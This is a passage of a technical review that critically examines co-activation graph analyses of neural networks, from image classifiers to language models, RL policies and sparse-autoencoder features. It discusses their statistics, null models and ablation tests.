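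Another test compared the classes' neighbours in the graph. The *Jaccard similarity* of two classes is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. If "shirt" has 40 neighbours, "coat" has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Horta computed this similarity for all 45 pairs of classes and counted how often the network mistook one class in each pair for the other. The Spearman correlation between similarity and the number of mistakes was 0.50 for digits and 0.66 for clothing.

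Horta suggests that the shared units might cause the mistakes and that retraining them could help the network tell the classes apart, but the correlation does not show this. Shirts and coats look alike, which could by itself explain why many units respond to both and why the network confuses them. The shared units might even be the ones that separate clothing with sleeves from shoes, so retraining them could make the network worse. The comparison is also partly circular if Horta counted mistakes on the same test pictures the group used to build the graphs, because every shirt the network mistook for a coat would then have contributed to both sides of the comparison.

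### Removing units

Horta and colleagues next tested whether central nodes in the graph are important to the network. They ranked the units by degree and by PageRank, removed them one at a time by setting their weights and biases to zero, and tracked the network's accuracy. They did this twice for each ranking, once starting from the highest-ranked unit and once from the lowest.

Ranking units by PageRank worked as hoped in all three networks. Accuracy fell sharply when the group removed the highest-ranked units first and stayed stable for longer when it removed the lowest-ranked first. Ranking by degree gave no consistent pattern. Removing high-degree units seriously reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, the effect was the opposite on Fashion-MNIST, and the order made little difference on the digits. The paper shows these results only as curves. It has no curve for removing units at random, so it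 is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy was due to the choice of units.

The difference between the two rankings is surprising. For an undirected graph, the paper defines degree as the sum of a unit's edge weights, $D(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}$, and PageRank by

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{PR(j)}{D(j)}.$$

Without random jumps, $d$ is 1 and the first term vanishes. Now suppose that every unit's PageRank is its degree times a constant $c$. Each term in the sum becomes $A_{ij}\,cD(j)/D(j) = cA_{ij}$, so

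$$PR(i) = \sum_j cA_{ij} = cD(i),$$

which is what we assumed. In a connected graph there is no other solution, apart from the choice of $c$. PageRank without jumps is therefore exactly proportional to weighted degree, and both rankings would remove the same units in the same order. PageRank's reputation for taking account of important neighbours comes from directed graphs such as the web, where a page can link to thousands of others without getting a link back.

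Horta and colleagues respond to the mismatch only by saying that a node with low degree can still have high PageRank, so the results do not contradict each other. By the argument above, this could be true only because of the random jumps, which favour units whose neighbours have few other edges. For example, suppose that a hub unit has four neighbours with no other edges, and that six other units are all connected to each other. Every edge has a weight of 1, except for one edge of negligible weight that connects the two groups. With $d = 0.85$, the hub has a PageRank of 0.216 and each of the six has 0.091, although the hub's degree is 4 and theirs is 5.

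So the jumps can change the ranking, but it is not clear that they changed it much here. The paper does not report $d$ or the correlation between the two rankings. On the MobileNetV2 graph, its stopping rule should have brought them closer together. The group started every unit's PageRank at 1 and repeated the formula until no score changed by more than 0.001. True PageRank scores add up to 1, so with 4,012 units the average is 0.00025, a quarter of the permitted change. If $d$ was 0.85 and the group followed this recipe exactly, the calculation would have stopped while most of a typical score was still left over from the starting value, and the repeated steps would have spread that remainder roughly in proportion to degree. This fits the CIFAR-10 result, where both rankings found damaging units, but it does not help explain the results on the two smaller networks.

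The software may explain this. The paper defines a unit's degree as the sum of its edge weights, but Horta's thesis defines it as the number of edges. A unit with 100 edges of weight 0.31 has a higher degree than one with 50 edges of weight 0.8 under the thesis's definition, but a lower degree under the paper's. The group also stored the graphs in Neo4j, a graph database that gives every edge a direction, which its PageRank routine follows by default. If they stored each edge as running from the earlier unit to the later one and kept the default, the PageRank scores would have risen towards the outputs, as in the computational graph. The most central nodes might then have included the output units. Neither text says that the group exempted these from removal, and removing the output for "sandal" would make the network misclassify every picture of a sandal.

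Horta suggests that low PageRank could identify units to prune from a network, but says he has not built a competitive pruning method. He also considers the meaning of each centrality measure in these graphs an open problem.

### Correlation without influence

A unit has a high degree in this graph when its activations correlate with those of many other units. Such a unit could be important, or it could be redundant because the others can replace it. Redundancy would explain why removing high-degree units did so little harm on Fashion-MNIST.

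A unit's activity can be correlated with that of other units without influencing them. Suppose we add a copy of a hidden unit with the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of zero. The copy has the same activation as the original on every picture, so it has the same edges to all other units, the same degree and the same PageRank. Yet removing the copy changes nothing else in the network, because it doesn't affect any other unit. The computational graph distinguishes the copy from the original by its zero outgoing weights, which the co-activation graph doesn't include.

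Paths are also hard to interpret. If units A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.28. A path from A to C through B therefore doesn't imply that A and C are correlated. Horta proposes studying "information flow and frequent paths" in the graph to find out how a network forms biased decisions, but the edges represent correlations, not signals passing between units. Tracing a decision through the network requires the weights, or experiments that change one unit and measure the effect on others.

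### Communities from random mixtures

If two units are each very strongly correlated with a third, they must also be correlated with each other, so very strong correlations produce triangles in any system. Correlations at the threshold of 0.3 don't guarantee triangles, but triangles are still more common than in a random graph with the same number of edges, and modularity can be fairly high even if the units have no organisation.

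Suppose thousands of units each compute a weighted sum of the same two independent signals, such as the brightness of a picture and the amount of green in it. Each unit has its own two random weights, drawn from the same bell curve. If each unit's weights are plotted as an arrow on a flat surface, the arrows point evenly in all directions, so the units form no groups. The correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

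A correlation above 0.3 means an angle below 72.5 degrees, so 40% of all pairs have an edge. Three quarters of the pairs among a unit's neighbours are also within 72.5 degrees of each other, so the clustering coefficient is 0.75, compared with 0.40 if the same number of edges were placed at random. Cutting the circle into three equal slices gives a modularity of 0.41 with edges weighted by correlation, or 0.36 with all edges weighted equally. The position of the cuts is arbitrary because the circle has no natural gaps.

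Horta reports a modularity above 0.4 for both small networks and takes this to mean that the communities are denser regions of the graph. That is correct, but the slices of the circle are also denser regions. The MobileNetV2 graph is much sparser than this example, so its 0.489 isn't directly comparable to the 0.41. Random mixtures of 44 signals instead of two would give a graph about as sparse as MobileNetV2's. By a rough calculation, that graph's clustering coefficient would be about 0.10, still more than four times what randomly placed edges would give.

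Modularity compares a graph with one whose edges are placed at random, but correlations can't be placed at random because each depends on the others. Researchers who turn recordings of real neurons into graphs face the same difficulty. In *Dynamical networks*, Humphries argues for using network science to describe the activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons recorded at once. Any such description needs a *null model*, a version of the data without the structure in question. Shuffling the pictures separately for each unit gives too weak a null model. With 10,000 pictures, practically no correlation above 0.3 would survive, so the shuffled graph would have no edges and every real graph would look organised. Random mixtures with as many shared signals as the real activations would be a fairer comparison. Horta's untrained network is another good null model, since it has the same wiring and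 can use the same pictures, but a single random network doesn't show how much the score varies between random networks.

### The threshold, the average and the pictures

Three choices that have nothing to do with the network's weights affect which edges appear. The group discuss the first two.

They chose the threshold of 0.3 by trial. Horta explains that a higher value would have cut some of the classes off from the rest of the graph. The 2021 paper says that the threshold biases both the communities and the centralities, while the thesis says only that it can. Neither checks this by repeating an analysis at, say, 0.25 or 0.35, which would have been simple. Horta dropped negative correlations to suit Louvain and PageRank, but he says they may carry useful information, since the absence of a feature can matter for a decision, and suggests storing them as a separate type of edge.

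Because the method averages each feature map, two filters that always respond in opposite corners of the same pictures will appear strongly correlated. The average also mixes strength with area, because one location with an activation of 8 counts the same as eight locations with an activation of 1. Horta defends the averaging by arguing that most values in a feature map are zero after the ReLU and that averaging keeps the graph small. He suggests giving each filter several nodes, one for each region of the picture. This would restore some of the position information, but it would not separate a filter's part patterns as the explanatory graph does.

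The choice of pictures may matter most. Suppose two units are independent within any one class, but each averages two standard deviations more activity for cars than for everything else. If half of the pictures show cars, the ordinary correlation between the units is 0.5, well above the threshold. If a tenth show cars, as in CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.26 and the edge disappears. If all of them show cars, it is zero. The edge does show that both units respond to cars, but whether it appears depends on the proportion of cars in the sample, even when the network stays the same.

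Small samples make correlations noisy. With 50 pictures, about 1.7% of unrelated pairs would have a correlation above 0.3 by chance, which is not far below the 2.3% of pairs with an edge in the MobileNetV2 graph. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have 10,000 pictures each, so noise should not be a problem if the group used most of them. Building one graph from each half of the test set would show how stable the edges are.

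### Taxonomies of classes

The split into animals and vehicles raised the question of whether networks also learn finer hierarchies. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues tried to extract a full tree of concepts from the co-activation graph and compare it with WordNet, a database of word meanings. In WordNet, a German shepherd is a kind of shepherd dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to "entity".

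The method first turns each node into a vector, using either Node2Vec or FastRP. Node2Vec takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that appear on the same walks. FastRP compresses the table of edges by random projection. The method then keeps only the vectors of the output classes and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. This produces a tree without labels.

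To label the tree, the method scores how well each cluster $c$ matches each WordNet concept $t$. If $N_c$ is the number of classes in the cluster, $N_t$ the number that belong to the concept and $N_{c,t}$ the number in both, the score is

$$F(c,t) = \frac{2N_{c,t}}{N_c + N_t}.$$

In Horta's example, the only animals in a dataset are two classes of dogs and two of cats, and one cluster contains all four. The score is 2×2/(4+2), or 0.67, for "dog" and 1 for "animal", so the method labels the cluster "animal". It assigns one cluster to each concept and deletes the clusters left over.

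A similar score measures the agreement between the links in the finished tree and those in WordNet. The direct score counts only links from a concept to its immediate parent, while the transitive score also counts links to more distant ancestors. Placing German shepherds immediately under "dog" is a mistake by the first measure and correct by the second. These are the best scores that Horta reports with Node2Vec:

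| Network | CIFAR-100, direct | CIFAR-100, transitive | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 / ResNet-152 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchy-aware ResNet | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The ResNet row refers to ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-152 for ImageNet. The last row refers to versions of these networks with extra branches, which Horta and colleagues trained to predict broader categories as well as classes.

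The table's labels "direct" and "transitive" are probably swapped. Even a tree with random branches puts every class somewhere below "entity", which is always correct by the transitive measure, while nearly all its direct links should be wrong. An untrained network should therefore score higher on the transitive measure than on the direct one, but in the table it scores lower. The networks rank in the same order either way.

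All the trained networks did much better than the untrained one, so the graph contains information about how classes relate. The comparison between architectures is less convincing. Horta and colleagues see an influence of depth, but the gap between VGG-16 and ResNet is larger on CIFAR-100, where the two networks have almost the same number of layers, than on ImageNet, where one has 16 and the other 152. To save computation, they also built the ImageNet graph of ResNet-152 from only eight of its roughly 150 convolutional layers, plus the output. With FastRP, the three trained networks scored nearly the same on ImageNet by the measure labelled direct (0.47, 0.48 and 0.49).

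The broader categories used to train the hierarchy-aware networks came from WordNet, which was also used to score the results. This gives those networks an advantage that has little to do with the graph. Their higher scores show that they retained some of what they were taught and that the method can detect it. In one part of the ImageNet tree, the hierarchy-aware network had one wrong link under "amphibian", while VGG-16 had seven, including one that classed plants as amphibians.

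Horta also compared the class vectors with the networks' mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between the similarity of two classes' vectors and the number of times the network confused the two classes was 0.24 to 0.48. On ImageNet it was only 0.12 to 0.16, although the class vectors matched WordNet better there (0.43 to 0.61) than on CIFAR-100 (0.09 to 0.36). A graph that reflects human categories well may therefore be a poor guide to which classes a network confuses.

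### Explaining mistakes in words

The thesis also uses the graph to explain individual mistakes. Horta fine-tuned a VGG-16 to recognise 200 bird species, which it did with 86% accuracy, and added three kinds of nodes to its co-activation graph: photographs, species from the bird database WhatBird, and attributes such as a blue back or a hooked bill. Each photograph is linked to the units it activates unusually strongly, found by the same standardising and rounding as in the embedding graph. Each class is linked to its species, and each attribute to the species and photographs that have it.

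The network misclassified one photograph of a black-footed albatross as a blue jay. The method lists the attributes that differ between the two species and estimates from the activated units which species' value the photograph has for each one. It uses *personalised PageRank*, in which the random walk always restarts from the photograph, so attributes that are easy to reach from it score highly. Horta divides each score by the attribute's ordinary PageRank so that common attributes don't always score highest. He also removes the class and species nodes for this step, so that the answer cannot leak in through them.

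For the albatross, the method predicted blue as the main colour, a blue back and white underparts, all of which match the blue jay. It ruled out the bill and nape as causes because its predictions for them matched the albatross. It then filled in a template to explain that the network chose blue jay because it had identified blue instead of brown, and so on. It added in a second sentence that the network would more likely have chosen the albatross with brown in those places.

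When the method had to choose between two values of an attribute, it was right 77% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the attribute. It was best at telling pink from white underparts (99%) and worst at telling purple from pink (45%). Horta does not compare these figures with the accuracy of always guessing the more common value, which can be high. The dataset has 1,443 birds whose main colour is brown and 27 whose main colour is pink, so always answering "brown" for that pair would be right 98% of the time. He also does not test whether the edges between units help, or whether the edges from photographs to units would be enough.

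Even a correct attribute may not be the cause of the mistake. The bird in the photograph does look blue, and units that respond to blue were active, but the network might have relied on the bird's posture or the background. Horta checked the explanations by eye and found them compatible with the pictures, which shows that the attributes were present but not that they caused the mistakes. Recolouring the bird would test the prediction in the template's second sentence. Horta and colleagues tried this with image-generating networks that change one attribute of a picture at a time. The changes affected the classifications, but "not as strongly as we expected". He attributes this to the poor resolution of the generated pictures and the difficulty of changing several attributes at once, and planned to repeat the test with newer image generators. Another possibility is that some of the explanations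 were wrong.

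## Activation graphs of transformers, language models and control policies

Anyone who builds an activation graph of a language model or control policy must first decide what counts as one observation, and that choice can reverse the sign of a correlation. For a co-activation graph of an image classifier, the choice is fairly clear, because each photograph gives one number per unit. In a language model, every unit has a new activation for every word. In a policy that drives a simulated taxi, each action affects the next input.

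### Transformer encoders

A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder is a transformer that takes in the whole text at once. In every layer, it gives each token a list of numbers, and each place in the list is a hidden unit. In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) extended the co-activation graph to encoders that classify texts. The nodes are the hidden units of the encoder layers, and the strength of an edge is the correlation between the activations of the two units it connects. They built graphs for a small transformer of their own and for BERT, a pre-trained encoder.

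They found clusters of classes with related meanings, and the networks more often confused classes that were similar in the graph. Horta had found this in image classifiers too, and the same objection applies here, because texts on related subjects use similar words.

A hidden unit in an encoder has one value per token, so like a filter it has many values per input. One can average them, keep only the value at the token from which the classifier reads its answer, or treat every token as a separate observation. Suppose one unit responds to nouns and another to verbs, and three texts each consist of one noun and one verb. Each unit has an activation of 2 on its own kind of word in the first text, 4 in the second and 6 in the third, and 0 on the other kind. Averaged over each text, both units have activations of 1, 2 and 3, so their correlation is 1. Across the six tokens, their correlation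 is −0.75. The same two units can therefore have a strong edge or none, depending on how the analyst handles the token values.

In *Towards Semantic Understanding of Graph Neural Network Layers*, Raj and Mileo (2026) tracked activations through the layers of graph neural networks, which take graphs as inputs. They found that adding layers could raise accuracy without making the groups of neurons more meaningful, and sometimes made the groups less meaningful. They also say that deeper layers can make neurons less specialised and so lead to mistakes. But they acknowledge in the review correspondence for *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers embedding with Functional-Semantic Activation Mapping* that they have not yet suppressed any neurons to test the effect, so it is still a guess that the loss of specialisation causes the mistakes.

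### A policy that drives a taxi

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Gross and Spieker (2025) studied a trained network, or policy, in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The policy controls a taxi that picks up passengers in a small grid world without running out of fuel. Its inputs include the positions of the taxi and passenger, the passenger's destination, the fuel level and the number of jobs completed. It outputs six scores, each estimating the future reward for one action.

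Unlike labelled photographs, the taxi's states come without labels, so Gross and Spieker used formal verification to select and label them. Starting from the initial state, their program computes the policy's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for the new states. The resulting model leaves out states that the policy would never reach. It is a chain of states with known transition probabilities and no choices left, which the model checker Storm can analyse exactly. For example, Storm can confirm that the taxi finishes one job with probability 1. The states relevant to that property then serve as the sample for the graph.

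There were only 12 such states for finishing one job and 206 for finishing two. With 12 observations, about 17% of unrelated pairs of units would have a correlation above 0.3 by chance. The graph built from the model checker's states can therefore be very noisy, even though the model checker's result is exact.

PageRank gave different rankings for the two properties. The highest-ranked hidden unit was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two. Among the inputs, the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed ranked highest for two jobs. When Gross and Spieker cut the connections leaving these inputs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. They suggest that the taxi was now choosing at random among the four possible destinations. For one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, the horizontal coordinate of the destination and the number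 of jobs completed. Cutting the connections from those inputs reduced the probability to zero.

This is a real intervention, but it is weak evidence for the ranking. A taxi needs to know where to go, so almost any sensible method would rank the destination near the top. Gross and Spieker also report no comparison with cutting the lowest-ranked inputs. The one-job result is odd too, because the number of completed jobs stays at 0 until the first job ends, and cutting the connections from an input of 0 changes nothing. If the policy receives the raw count, the failure must come from the other two inputs. The destination doesn't change during the first job either, so any correlation with it depends on the few states at the end.

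The interventions covered only inputs, so the rankings of hidden units remain correlational. Gross and Spieker observe that the second hidden layer was the most relevant on average and suggest that most of the decision is complete by that layer. PageRank on a correlation graph can't show this, because it doesn't measure when a decision forms.

The Louvain communities for the two properties overlapped by about 97%, with a modularity of 0.29 for one job and 0.25 for two. Gross and Spieker also split the 206 states by how much the choice of action mattered. They counted a state as critical if the policy's highest and lowest scores differed by at least 100, as they did in 22 states. The communities for critical and other states overlapped by about 93%, and those for two properties of a cleaning robot by 95%. They conclude that the same regions of the network handle both cases. That may be right,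 but units with similar incoming weights will be correlated in almost any sample, so some overlap would occur even if the network used them differently. The small differences in modularity mean little when one sample has 12 states and another has 206.

### Communities within one layer

Both of these graphs describe a fully trained network. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, by Sakib Mostafa and Debajyoti Mondal, follows a graph of a single layer throughout training. The nodes come from a list of the 50 most active units for each class, and edges join units that are often active together.

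They built this graph at 20 points during training, for networks that classified digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and diseased or healthy leaves. In the first layer of the digits network, the number of units on only one digit's list rose from 110 to 156. The digits 4 and 9, which look alike, still shared 24 units that were on no other digit's list, down from 28.

Mostafa and Mondal expected the classes' groups to become better communities as accuracy rose. They used a version of modularity that allows communities to overlap. In the last hidden layer, its correlation with training accuracy was 0.77 for digits, 0.78 for clothing, 0.62 for leaves and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. With ordinary modularity, the correlations were 0.23, 0.62, 0.46 and −0.49, respectively.

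Much of this rise comes from how they build the graph. Each class adds edges only between its own 50 units. If ten classes shared no units, the graph would split into ten separate groups with a modularity of about 0.9, however the units within each group behaved. So modularity here mainly measures how little the classes' lists overlap, which the counts of 110 and 156 show more directly. The correlations with accuracy are also easy to get, because both quantities tend to rise during training and all 20 measurements come from one run.

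As a control, Mostafa and Mondal trained networks on pictures of digits and clothing with randomly assigned labels. The correlations in the last hidden layer were lower, at 0.48 and 0.26. But these networks never got above about 12% training accuracy, so there was hardly any improvement for modularity to correlate with. A network large enough to memorise the random labels would be a better control, because its accuracy would rise without any meaningful classes to learn.

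### Correlation graphs of language models

*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts the next token of a text, with lower values being better. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a graph of a model's correlated units can be used to estimate the perplexity of the text it is reading.

Their graph has one node for each hidden unit of a single layer. Each edge is the Pearson correlation between two units over the 256 to 1,024 tokens of one text, so every text gets its own graph. For each model, they made about 10,000 graphs from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They trained a probe, a small separate predictor, on 80% of the graphs and tested it on the rest. The baseline was a probe trained on activations. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity that the better of two probes explained.

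| Model | Probe on activations | Probe on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.91 |

The graph also predicted the dates of artworks and the locations of places better, though by a smaller margin. For locations, GPT-2's figure rose from 0.57 to 0.65. The perplexity result held for models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the middle layers worked best.

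Zheng and colleagues conclude that the graph contains far more information than the activations. This can't be literally true, because they calculate the graph from the activations. A fairer reading is that the graph preserves information lost by summarising each unit's activations over a text as a single number. The graph is also a much longer summary, since a layer of Pythia-160M has 768 units but 294,528 pairs of units. Even with only 1% of the edges, where $R^2$ was still above 0.6, the graph probe had several times as many numbers as a probe with one value per unit. Giving the activation probe a comparably detailed summary, such as averages over many short stretches of the text, would show whether the correlations themselves matter.

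Text length might also help the probe. Correlations over 256 tokens are noisier than correlations over 1,024, so the overall spread of a graph's correlations is a clue to text length. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for its later predictions. Testing the probe on texts of equal length would rule this out.

The probe also takes the table of correlations as one long list of numbers and does not use graph structure such as paths or communities. Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet identified motifs, small-world structure or modularity. Degree is the only graph measure in their main experiments.

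They averaged the graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over all texts and picked the 50 units with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were also among the top units in every text. Then they fixed the highest-degree 1% of units in a middle layer at zero and tested the model on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Accuracy fell by 45.4% to 69.8% across five models. Zeroing the same number of random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%, but always by less than zeroing the highest-degree units.

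This is much stronger causal evidence than Horta and colleagues had for image classifiers, where removing high-degree units before others had no consistent effect, and it includes the random control that their curves lacked. The larger models lost more accuracy, but probably not because they rely more on hubs. All five models may have fallen to chance, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. If the losses are percentages of the original accuracy, falling to chance is a 46% loss for a model that starts at 46% and a 69% loss for one that starts at 80%.

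It is less certain that these units matter because of their place in a network. Transformers often have a few units with extreme values on particular tokens, especially the first. Suppose two units vary independently over a text of 512 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, except that both have an activation of 100 on the first token. Their Pearson correlation is 0.95, although they are unrelated on the other 511 tokens. Such units would be connected hubs in every text, and setting them to zero would probably wreck the model. The comparison with the most active units counts against extreme values as the explanation, unless some of those values are negative or are hidden by averaging. Spearman's correlation, which Horta used, would settle the question more easily, since one extreme token can hardly affect it.

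Zheng and colleagues also tested two applications, pruning and hallucination detection. Removing the lowest-degree 10% of units from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered accuracy by 2.86%, and removing 25% lowered it by 11.73%. WANDA, a standard pruning method, did worse at 25%. For hallucination detection, they trained probes that improved accuracy by up to 9.73% over activation-based methods. The true and false answers came from a dataset, not from the model itself, so the probes learned to distinguish the model's states when processing true answers from its states when processing false ones.

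### Attention heads and a test by removal

A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights that determine how much information that token receives from each of the tokens available to it. Heads are convenient graph nodes because a model of this size has a few hundred of them and researchers already know what some of them do. For example, previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.

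Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether heads that are active together also work together. For 2,000 texts, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight at one chosen token. The head's value $s_i$ is $+1$ if this weight is above the head's own median and $-1$ if it isn't, so every head is "on" for half of the texts. The edges come from an *Ising model*, which predicts each head from all the others:

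$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1\mid\text{other heads})}{P(s_i=-1\mid\text{other heads})}=2\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j+2h_i.$$

The coupling $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge, and $h_i$ sets how often head $i$ is on when the others give no clue.

If two heads are correlated only because both depend on a third, their coupling is zero as long as the model includes the third head. The method cannot correct for influences that are not nodes, such as the subject of the text.

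Xu divided the heads into communities, removed one promising community from each model and compared the effect with that of removing five random sets of heads of the same size. Loss measures prediction error, so removing a useful community should raise it. OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are ordinary language models with about a billion parameters. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of 64 sub-networks in every layer. The synthetic texts contain a repeated pattern that the model should continue.

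| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, texts used to find the community | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts all four tests of the ordinary models as passes, one of them weak. The strongest case is OLMo on natural text, where the share of correct predictions also fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. On the synthetic texts, OLMo was right only 1% of the time before Xu removed anything, so the experiment damaged an ability the model barely had.

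The random sets are not always a fair comparison. On synthetic text, Xu drew them from the same layers as the community, and removing the community did about two standard deviations more damage than removing the random sets. On natural text, the random heads seem to have come from anywhere in the model, while OLMo's community lay entirely in the first two layers. Because removing early heads disturbs everything after them, the difference of 36 standard deviations in that test may partly reflect where the heads were. Comparing the community with random heads from the first two layers would show how much of the difference is due to location.

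Pythia's result on natural text is also weaker than Xu suggests. The loss rose by only 0.05, but the *logit* of the correct token (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) fell by 3.0. Xu takes this as evidence that later layers partly repaired the damage. But probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so subtracting 3 from every logit would leave them unchanged. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, so its small rise means that this probability barely fell on average. The drop in correct predictions from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the heads matter.

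In OLMoE, clustering all the natural texts together produced communities unrelated to the known types of heads. Xu suspected that different routes through the experts were obscuring the pattern, so he sorted the texts into four groups by route and repeated the analysis in each. In one group of 637 texts, the agreement with known head types rose from 0.006 to 0.191, on a scale where chance is 0. In ten random divisions of the texts, the best values averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.191. Although this community would count as a discovery by the usual standards, removing it improved the model's predictions, especially on texts outside the group.

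Xu tested only one community per case, chosen for its isolation, size and agreement with the known types of heads, so the study doesn't show how many communities would pass. It does show that a community can be statistically convincing without being useful to the model, which none of the earlier tests of modularity could have revealed. Xu concludes that co-activation can be used to identify candidate groups of heads, but that only removing a group can confirm it. The OLMoE case supports this well.

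### Sparse-autoencoder features as nodes

Units and heads often respond to several unrelated things. The explanatory graph dealt with this by splitting filters into part patterns. In language models, researchers more often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, describe the method. Each direction $d_i$ belongs to a feature, and the coefficient $f_i$ is the feature's strength. The autoencoder approximates the activations $x$ by

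$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant. Training tries to minimise the error plus a penalty for each active feature:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0.$$

The last term counts the nonzero coefficients. There are usually many more features than units, but only a few are active at once. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Features tend to fit this description better than units do, which makes them attractive as graph nodes.

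Li and colleagues used about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a language model from Google. On average, 41 are active at a time. They fed the model 50,000 documents in blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often two features were active in the same block. They tried several ways of turning these counts into edge weights, and the *phi coefficient* worked best. If $n_{11}$ is the number of blocks with both features, $n_{00}$ the number with neither, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers with only one of them, it is

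$$\varphi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

$\varphi$ is the Pearson correlation for values of 0 and 1. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are active together in 60 blocks, $\varphi$ is 0.56. If they are active together in 10, as expected by chance, $\varphi$ is 0. Li and colleagues also tried measuring the share of blocks on which the features agree. That share would be high in both cases, at 92% and 82%, because rare features are both inactive in most blocks.

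Dividing the graph into two clusters separated features for code and mathematics from features for English text. With three clusters, the English features split into one cluster for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these clusters "lobes", after the lobes of the brain. They also tested whether features in the same lobe have similar directions $d_i$, which the counts do not use. Agreement between the lobes and clusters of directions was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels.

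That rules out chance, but it doesn't mean the agreement is close. By a rough calculation, an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06 would be that far above chance for 16,000 features in two equal clusters. The evidence for the lobes is also correlational, and they may reflect the documents as much as Gemma. Code appears mostly in documents full of other code, so features for code will share blocks in any model that has such features.

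The length of a block also matters, as the choice between tokens and texts did for encoders. Two features that are never active in the same sentence can still appear together in every chapter. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) makes separate graphs for the sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a textbook. A feature is present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds the feature's own threshold, and its presence in longer passages is derived from the sentences. The method first discards features outside the textbook's subject, so that common ones do not dominate the graph, and then keeps each node's strongest neighbours. Keeping the strongest neighbours helps to find concepts that bridge two topics, but it makes degree a poor measure of importance, because even a feature with only weak associations keeps some neighbours.

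Another variant builds a separate graph for each feature. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026), the nodes are tokens that often appear near a feature's strong activations, and an edge joins tokens that occur close together. The method compares these graphs by the patterns of labels around their nodes. In GPT-2 Small, it found groups of features that shared punctuation, a script or the layout of code. Clustering the features by their directions missed some of these groups but scored higher on a measure of how consistently a cluster contained alphabetic tokens (0.760 against 0.516). The paper therefore presents the graphs as a supplement to the directions.

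Some features belong together because they divide up one continuous quantity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla et al., 2026) looked for groups of features that jointly cover concepts such as age, colour or temperature. Xu took the Ising method from this work. According to Xu, Bhalla's group checked whether the features in a community could together reconstruct the shape of the concept. This tests whether the community represents something coherent, but not whether the model uses it. Attribution graphs address the model's use of features more directly, by estimating how much features contribute to one another on a particular input.

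Graphs of autoencoder features have a difficulty that graphs of units don't, because the features are themselves learned. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its own training algorithm can recover all the features only if they don't occur together too often, and in its experiments on artificial data, recovery fails around the predicted threshold. If the same is true of other autoencoders, the concepts that should have the strongest edges in a co-occurrence graph are the ones most likely to be missing or merged into a single node.

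## Graph analysis that keeps the layered graph

Several groups have analysed the layered graph directly, changing only the edge weights or the algorithm. If Horta is right that a layered, acyclic shape hides meaningful insights, their analyses should reveal very little. Their evidence varies in quality, but most of its problems come from the weights or weak controls rather than the graph's shape. The acyclic shape is an advantage for tracing causes.

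### Edges weighted by shared information

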